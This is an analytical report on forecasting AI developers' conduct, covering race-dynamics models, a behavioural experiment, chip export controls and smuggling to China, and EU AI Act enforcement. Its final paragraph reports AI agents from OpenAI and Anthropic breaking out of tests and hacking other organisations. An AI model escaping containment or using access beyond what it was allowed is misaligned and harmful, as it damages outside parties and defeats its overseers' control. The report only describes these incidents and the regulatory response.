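In Gan's three-developer model, if one developer cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the level a common rule would set, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If one developer cuts only to 10 percent, its rivals slow to 46 percent and the risk falls to 68 percent. Applying the 10 percent limit to all three would lower the risk to 52 percent.

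Rivals don't always slow down, however. When one developer cuts back slightly, the others' response depends on how the prize compares with what each developer keeps regardless of who wins. With three developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount and speed up if it is less. With four, the threshold is eight times that amount. When one developer holds back, the others become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to take more care, but each extra month of lead also adds more to their chance of winning, which is a reason to speed up. The first effect is stronger if the prize is huge, and the second if it is modest.

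Real developers, unlike Gan's, differ from one another. The same reasoning suggests that Google, which has large businesses outside AI, is more likely than a company that only does AI to speed up when a rival pauses, although Google also has less reason to race in the first place.

More safety work doesn't remove the pressure either. When every developer raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls only to about 54 percent, because they also raise their research share to 75 percent. A common rule on speed would have a much larger effect, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, contains no such rule. In the model, developers would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, which restores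 some of the competition.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the paper, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Rivals have to believe the commitment, so a promise the company could drop next month would probably not be enough.

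Adding firms speeds up the race in this model too, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Gan gets the same result when the total danger at a given research share stays fixed as developers join. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, research shares can fall as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for illustration, that a company that stays out faces a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by others, which it values at −100. If it joins, the chance rises to 42 percent, but it has a one in five chance of winning a prize worth 50 if there is no catastrophe. Staying out is worth −40 and joining is worth −42 + 0.2 × 0.58 ×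 50, or about −36, so the company joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced and might say so in public.

Competitive pressure could explain why some AI company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may support industry-wide rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The spending doesn't prove that the warnings are insincere, since a sincere company under the same pressure would also spend.

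The effect of a shortage also depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A chip shortage could therefore slow a race between a few firms but make its outcome more dangerous.

### When restraint can last

In all these models, developers choose their speed once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger until one firm's capability passes the threshold. After that, both firms face a risk of disaster, which grows or stays the same as the leader moves further past the threshold. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

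The results resemble those of the small example above. If the danger is low, the firms race and can't sustain a shared safe pace. If it is high, they can both keep to the threshold, and unconditional racing no longer makes sense for either of them. In between, both racing and restraint are stable.

In one case that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, a firm with a small lead considers slowing to the safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe for good, and the leader gains from having slowed. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had never slowed. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough that a leader that expects its rival to keep racing will race as well.

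The two firms' finances, technology and positions are the same in both outcomes, so a forecaster who knew every constraint still could not tell which would occur. She would also need to know what the leading firm expects its rival to do. Public statements, private meetings and what the firms' leaders think of each other can all affect that expectation, so in this range people who emphasise individual leaders have a strong case against forecasting from constraints alone.

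Some facts still make restraint more likely. It lasts under a wider range of conditions when the danger is greater, when safety research advances faster and when firms are more patient. Patience depends partly on money, because a developer with enough cash for three years can give more weight to distant profits than one that has to impress investors within months.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens when rivals can see a firm's progress only after it releases a model. Suppose, for illustration, that releases come six months after the work and that the safety threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability. A firm that secretly starts to race can then gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone notices, and it keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing too. In the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if the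 delay is short enough. Outside evaluators such as the research organisation METR could shorten the delay by tracking a company's unreleased models. A developer that allows this lets its rivals see its restraint, which gives them less reason to race.

The three models differ on how a rival responds to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect it to slow down if it believes the commitment. In Gan's model, it may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms cooperate, the one that is behind runs at full speed until it catches up, then slows down. A rival that speeds up right after the leader pauses may therefore be rejecting the pause or catching up before joining it, and what it does after catching up is better evidence of which.

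### An experiment with paid players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and analysed the choices of 338. Players raced in pairs, each acting as a technology company. In every round, they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

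Two safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one played safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only winners, including players who tied, could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the 60 percent group, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

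Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players facing a maximum of 90 percent would be more careful than those facing 60 percent, and that players' general willingness to gamble would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group, 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group, and 64.0 percent in a 10 percent group that the researchers added later.

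They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In the fullest version of the analysis, when a player had just chosen safe development in a game at about the average gap, the odds of switching to an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without players' first moves (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe development and the rival had not, the estimate instead linked being ahead to more unsafe choices.

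Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Two unsafe players also earned more per round than two safe ones, so some people may have chosen unsafe development for the higher pay rather than from fear of losing. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in the models a catastrophe hits everyone. The players had a few pounds at stake and didn't answer to investors, boards or courts. The experiment gives forecasters some reason to think that developers copy a rival's haste, but little reason to expect a company to cut corners merely because it is behind.

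### Is it really a race?

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that racing behaviour doesn't prove that the incentives form a race. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so winning at chess gets them nothing. Similarly, AI developers may be hurrying to pull in a wooden horse that could hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A rival's hurry to pull in its own horse is not evidence that either horse is safe.

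The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes another common description of AI competition and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the danger. The small example above is a prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of disaster from haste is below 37.5 percent.

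Developers may also have reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with rivals. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He calculates that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive today count. A chief executive who agreed would move quickly even without competition.

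The best evidence on whether competition is the binding constraint comes from times when a rival falls behind, leaves the market or accepts a limit. A developer that hurries because of its rivals should then slow down, even if it was wrong to think it had to beat them, while one that hurries for Bostrom's reasons should carry on. If developers have misread their own incentives, as Grace thinks possible, new evidence or a good argument could slow them even if their rivals change nothing, and a forecast based only on constraints would miss this.

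### Predictions to check

The models and the experiment support several predictions that events could prove wrong:

- Developers speed up when a close competitor appears or visibly moves faster. They should put more compute into capability research or leave less time between releases. If new competitors arrive and neither changes, competition was probably not the binding constraint.
- Developers use part of any improvement in safety methods to go faster. In Gan's calculations, the faster race gives back 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.
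- The developers that ask for common rules are mainly those that consider the danger high and have rivals close behind them. Until such rules exist, they offer conditional commitments, promises that hold only if their rivals do the same. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Support for a rule that limits the leader's own research would be hard to explain that way.
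- If anyone slows down voluntarily, the leader moves first, and it does so when rivals can verify each other's unreleased work. A developer that is behind keeps going until it catches up, and before then it resists any rule that would freeze everyone's position.

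## Reading trade constraints

A developer needs chips to keep up with its rivals, but it can't always buy them, even if it has the money. Since 2022, the United States has limited Chinese developers' access to the best chips by restricting what Nvidia and other American chip designers may sell to China. Since 2025, China has also restricted what its own companies may buy.

Export rules come with dates and numbers, so a forecaster can write down in advance what effect each one should have, but governments keep changing the rules.

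### The rules and their reversals

The table combines the history in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* with details about the H20 chip from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. |
| October 2023 | It tightens the limits to catch chips designed to fall just below them. |
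| 2024 | Nvidia introduces the H20, a weaker chip that complies with the new limits. |
| April 2025 | The United States requires licences for the H20, which halts sales. |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restrictions, and China then restricts H20 imports. |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. |
| November 2026 | The United States restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China. |

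Under the H200 permission, Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country.

The Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but few arrived. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported negligible deliveries even though more buyers had licences. Sales then picked up a little. In its August guidance, Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China, but it sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November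 it said it had stopped shipping them and expected no more such sales in the near term.

### Which government's limit binds

An H200 reaches a Chinese developer legally only if the United States licenses it, China lets it in and the developer orders it. Legal imports therefore can't exceed the smallest of three numbers:

imports ≤ min(US licences, Chinese approvals, orders)

The United States had approved close to 900,000 chips, counting AMD's. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a July report that Chinese approvals might total fewer than 200,000. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

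Demand for H200s in China was high at the end of October, when sellers on the mainland's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of them, roughly three times the price a year earlier. By the shadow-price test, chips were a binding constraint on Chinese developers, and China's approval was the binding constraint on H200 imports, so another American licence would have been worth almost nothing. A forecaster who followed only the news from Washington would have expected large shipments in the spring of 2026, and might then have overestimated the effect of Nvidia's decision to stop shipping in November. China had already been refusing most deliveries, as Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

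The Chinese government could have let its companies have the chips they wanted, but it chose slower progress now so that China would depend less on American technology. For Alibaba, that choice is a constraint like any other. To predict it, though, a forecaster has to know something about what the government wants, because she can't work it out from Alibaba's position or from the shortage.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 created a different shortage. BIS (2026), the American agency that runs export controls, said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".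 That is about as much as 750 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chips that analysts use as a common unit.

This limit affects a lot of computing power. Foreign data centres supply about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI compute, according to an estimate from the advisory firm Hutong Research quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, or 24 percent according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Before the rule, the institute had projected that this rented compute would grow from about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

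### Renting and smuggling

A shortage of chips should push developers to rent them abroad, smuggle them, use Chinese ones or train more efficiently. Some of these make sense for other reasons too, so the forecaster has to ask what each company would have done without the shortage.

Renting compute abroad is the response that the chip limit explains best. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If Moonshot could have bought H200s freely in China, it would have had little reason to depend on data centres under foreign law. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is a less clear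 case because it would need some foreign servers for its foreign users anyway.

After the new rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia and looked harder for capacity in Europe. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre target, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work. The rule still lets a developer rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres, which helps it serve customers but not run one large training job. But suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that distributors are refusing to sell to anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese companies. A forecaster who reads only the legal text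 would underestimate the rule's effect, at least while suppliers are this nervous.

Smuggling has even fewer other explanations, since buyers wouldn't pay up to double for a chip they could buy legally at the normal price. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One method added up known cases of chips disappearing from legal supply chains and adjusted for undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

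The H20 ban of 2025 gives some evidence that export bans increase smuggling. Dealers sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips between April and July, and demand for them appeared to fall when the United States lifted the ban. It is unclear whether demand recovered after China imposed its own limits. The estimates count smuggled chips but don't show which developers used them.

### Training with less

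DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, describes training on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with the first American export limits. DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip for moving data and wrote their own communication code to make up for the slow connections. Though any company likes to save money, this work makes most sense for one that can't buy the faster chip. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

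It is harder to tell why other developers are efficient. Moonshot credits K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture. Zhipu (Z.ai) says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times as large. Chan, a China specialist who testified to a House committee in April 2026, attributes the Chinese industry's interest in efficiency to scarce compute, scarce capital and government priorities. Capital probably matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Companies with so little income would have to economise even if Nvidia were allowed to sell them any chip.

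Developers can also save compute through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation, and blamed developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

### Switching to Chinese chips

US export limits give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but their purchases suggest they still prefer Nvidia's chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker card that complies with the export rules, worth more than $35 billion at list price. The pressure to use Chinese chips comes largely from the Chinese government, which wanted companies to keep Nvidia's H200s for training and run finished models on Chinese processors.

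Chinese factories can't make enough AI chips to meet demand. The country's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the newest chips. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies lithography machines and memory as the main bottlenecks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cited in June 2026 testimony an estimate that Huawei would make 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States. On either comparison, a developer that loses 10,000 rented Nvidia chips can't simply order Chinese replacements.

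### Open weights

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi have all published the weights of some of their models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer without enough chips to serve users worldwide might therefore publish its weights so that other companies can do so, and some observers see open release as a result of export controls.

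There is little historical evidence that chip shortages caused by export controls lead developers to release model weights. Zhipu and Tsinghua University released the weights of GLM-130B in August 2022, two months before the first controls. Meta released its Llama models while it was one of Nvidia's largest customers.

Other motives explain open release at least as well. Foreign businesses that don't know a Chinese developer, or won't send it their data, can try a free model on their own machines. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a popular open model brings it customers, though serving them takes more of its scarce chips. Xiaomi makes its money from phones and cars. The Chinese government wants the whole economy to adopt AI, and free models help. Liang has called DeepSeek's openness more of a cultural choice than a commercial one, and said it helps attract staff.

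Scarcity can also push a developer to keep its models closed. If each new model takes longer to train and costs more, the developer can less easily afford to give it away. The November rule should therefore hardly change a forecaster's estimate of whether the next Kimi or GLM model will be open. She can test the scarcity explanation by comparing Moonshot, which rents its chips, with Alibaba, which owns many data centres. If the explanation is right, Moonshot will stay more open than Alibaba as rented chips disappear.

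### Why timing is easier to predict than capability

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 and missed the date. A person familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to American companies' better defences against distillation. The new chip rule can't be the main reason for the missed date, because it took effect only on the 19th, but the same person expected it to push the release into early 2027 or later.

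Moonshot is a cleaner test. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally arrive around January 2027. A person who knows the company's operations expects the usual six-month gap to grow to 12 months or more if Moonshot loses all its foreign compute, which would push K4 to around the middle of 2027. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to get licences, so a January release would be little evidence about the rule's effect. A summer release would be consistent with the rule delaying K4, although the defences against distillation could also be the cause.

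A developer that releases models less often is further behind on average, even if each new model is as close to the leaders at release as before. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model matches what American leaders had four months earlier, and that the leaders improve steadily. With six months between releases, the developer is four months behind on release day and ten months behind just before the next release, for an average of seven. With 12 months between releases, the lag grows from four months to 16 and averages ten.

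Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to a January 2026 comparison by Epoch AI. In a December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Both estimates predate the November rule, so forecasters can use them as a baseline for measuring its effect.

A forecast based on chip supply alone would have overestimated the gap. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability each year to a third of the previous year's level. A country with 1/7.2 of the compute would then reach each level log(7.2)/log(3) = 1.8 years later, or about 22 months, which is about three times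 the measured lag.

Chinese developers rent chips that don't count towards China's 10 percent, read published research and can distil American models, all of which can close the gap. Also, no developer uses all of its country's chips on one model. A forecaster would have to estimate all of these factors to predict how good Kimi K4 will be. But she can predict that Moonshot will look for chips in Europe and release K4 late if she knows only that it has lost its usual supply and can't replace it at home.

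### Forecasts and results

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, predicted in late 2023 that chip smuggling into China, then fairly small, would grow. CNAS (2025) later estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, perhaps a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year. By Epoch AI's estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds in 2025, and their total computing power tripled because smugglers had switched to newer chips.

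| Forecast | Made | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip smuggling to China will grow (CNAS) | Late 2023 | Correct, by Epoch AI's estimates |
| H200 sales will erode the American lead (critics cited by Reuters) | Around December 2025 | Hardly tested, because China let few chips in |
| Chinese companies' rented compute will reach 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027 (Institute for Progress) | Before the November 2026 rule | The rule removed the assumption behind it |
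| Huawei's share of Nvidia's output could be around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | Open |
| GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later (source cited by The Business Times) | November 2026 | Open |
| Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027 (source cited by The Business Times) | November 2026 | Open |

The smuggling forecast depended only on the assumption that some buyers would break a rule if obeying it hurt them enough. The H200 and rental forecasts depended on what two governments would do next, and both were out of date within about a year.

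### What Nvidia's position predicted

Nvidia wants to sell chips in a market where it had a 55 percent share in 2025, by Hutong Research's estimate. A forecaster who knew only this would expect it to design chips just inside each new limit, lobby for licences and resist any duty to track its products. Nvidia did all three. It designed the H20 and the RTX Pro 5500 to fit within the limits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before Trump allowed H200 sales. It has developed software that can show which country a chip is in, but it opposed a bill that would require such checks.

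Nvidia's position is less useful for predicting how hard it would fight. Colette Kress, who was running the company in November 2026, said the new rule would not reduce total revenue because other customers were already waiting for its newest chips. But the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. If Kress is right, losing a Chinese customer costs Nvidia little for now, and the lobbying makes more sense as a way to keep Chinese rivals from growing. Huang made a similar case in public. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market.

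The same analysis could not predict how far the lobbying would succeed. Nvidia also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The article treats the H200 permission as a sign of Huang's strong personal relationship with Trump.

In November Huang lost his job for 11 days in a scandal over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the authorities were investigating over chip smuggling. Nvidia stopped H200 shipments while he was away, but any leader would have had reason to stop them. China was refusing most of the chips, so stopping would lose few sales. Continuing had become risky because the government had announced its new rule a day or so earlier and Congress was considering tougher laws. The halt is therefore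 weak evidence that the change of leader made the difference.

Individuals clearly mattered to Huang's return. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the board ruled it out on 17 November and reinstated him six days later, after what the board called input from senior levels of the government. Trump said he had felt strongly about it. The board had a reason to listen because Nvidia needs the government's licences to sell in China, but a forecaster could not have predicted from the company's accounts what the president would ask for.

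Forecasters can use Huang's return to test the two explanations for the halt. If Nvidia still doesn't ship H200s even though China starts to admit them in large numbers and the American licences remain valid, the political risk was probably the main cause. If Nvidia resumes shipments under the same rules, forecasters should give more weight to who runs the company.

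## Reading regulation

Export rules limit which chips a developer can get, while other laws limit what it can sell and what it must document first. To predict how a developer will respond to a law, it helps to ask whom the law covers, when it takes effect, who enforces it, what the penalty is, and what the cheapest lawful response would be. The last question usually matters most, because a company can do more than obey or break the law. It can also delay a launch, withhold one feature, or lobby for a change. It can threaten to leave the market too, but the threat is convincing only if the company can afford to leave.

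### Reading the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's guidance, these rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI is therefore covered as long as it sells in Europe.

Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission can add a model to this group because of its abilities or its number of users, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding these duties by training with slightly less compute.

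Open-source models are exempt from some of the rules unless they pose systemic risk. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of one model, Muse Spark Open, and kept a stronger one, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the exemption rewards this split. But the split is weak evidence that the law caused it, since Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best model closed.

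Duties and penalties under the AI Act started at different times. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines only since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Legislators can also move a date, so forecasters can't treat it as fixed. The duties for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them by 16 months to December 2027.

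The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which can demand documents, test models, require safety measures and impose fines. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its other powers if discussions aren't enough.

### What a fine costs and what exclusion costs

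The maximum fine is 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $60 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, and a 20 percent chance of being fined the maximum (all illustrative figures):

- maximum fine: 0.03 × $60 billion = $1.8 billion
- expected cost of the fine: 0.2 × $1.8 billion = $0.36 billion
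- yearly turnover at risk from exclusion: $60 billion / 5 = $12 billion

A 3 percent chance of losing a year's EU turnover of $12 billion is an expected loss of $360 million, the same as from a 20 percent chance of the maximum fine. The developer would lose less profit than turnover, because it would save some computing costs by not serving Europe. If it saved half of the $12 billion, the two threats would be equal at a 6 percent chance of exclusion. Even so, the power to restrict market access is the stronger constraint unless the Commission is very unlikely to use it.

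Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a developer that refuses risks a fine rather than exclusion from the market. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) goes further by allowing the Commission to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence so far points to one. Few large European businesses would want to keep using a model under such an order, whatever its developer decided.

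The Commission has constraints too. Exclusion would take a service away from European companies that depend on it and would probably anger the American government, so a forecaster should give exclusion a low but nonzero probability.

The fine looks small for a real developer such as Anthropic, which had revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion, or roughly 1 percent of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September. Paying it would be unpleasant but wouldn't stop Anthropic from doing anything it had planned.

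### Pricing the responses

The cheapest response depends on what is holding up compliance. Suppose the $60 billion developer has a new model ready, but its testers need two more months to finish the risk assessment that the Act requires. The model would add $100 million a month to its EU sales. One feature, which lets the model operate a computer by itself, accounts for most of the unfinished testing and would bring in $30 million of that. The developer could also hire outside testers for $50 million and finish on time. If it launches in Europe without complying, it faces the expected fine above and a 3 percent chance of a year's exclusion. Treating lost sales as a cost gives these illustrative totals:

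| Response | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Comply on time by hiring outside testers | 50 |
| Withhold the feature in the EU for two months | 60 |
| Delay the EU launch by two months | 200 |
| Launch without complying | 720 |

We expect this developer to hire the testers. If there are none to hire, it will probably launch without the feature. It would delay the whole model only if the unfinished testing affected all of it.

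The order changes if enforcement isn't credible. With a 2 percent chance of the maximum fine and no chance of exclusion, launching without complying has an expected cost of 0.02 × $1,800 million = $36 million and becomes the cheapest choice. News about whether the AI Office has enough staff and political support to act can therefore matter more to the forecast than another reading of the Act.

Lobbying is missing from the table because it rarely changes a rule in time for a particular launch. Companies mostly lobby over the next rule, or over how officials will apply the current one. In April, CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, commented on the draft of the July regulation and asked for stronger rights of defence, better protection for the models that officials test, and more legal certainty. Companies can comply with a law while lobbying against it, so lobbying is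 poor evidence that they plan to disobey.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Commission takes their commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny.

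As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the leading Chinese developers didn't sign.

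The companies' statements about the Code varied far more than their actions. Anthropic praised it for advancing transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed too, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, as Kroet (2025) reported. He objected to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. On the day xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter, it called parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A forecaster who relied on tone would have placed Google and xAI close to Meta, which said Europe was heading "down the wrong path".

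Incentives explain most of these decisions better than the companies' tone does. The duties apply whether or not a company signs, and signing makes it easier to show compliance. But Meta faced the same law and benefits and still refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties for model developers. It may have had less to lose, because it earns its money in Europe from advertising rather than from selling access to models. It may also have thought that signing would commit it to more than the Act requires. Or perhaps Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, disliked the Code. A forecaster looking only at constraints could have predicted that most developers would sign, but not that Meta would be the exception.

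Meta did sign a separate European code, on labelling AI-generated content, in July 2026, a few days after Google, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. Meta had been working on such labels since 2024, so it probably had to change little to comply.

Most of the large developers signed a year before the Commission could fine anyone, so a forecast based on fines alone doesn't easily account for the timing. The signatures are consistent with developers preparing for August 2026, reassuring business customers, or doing what they thought was right.

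### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Skipping those talks therefore made a formal request more likely.

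In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. It received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the replies.

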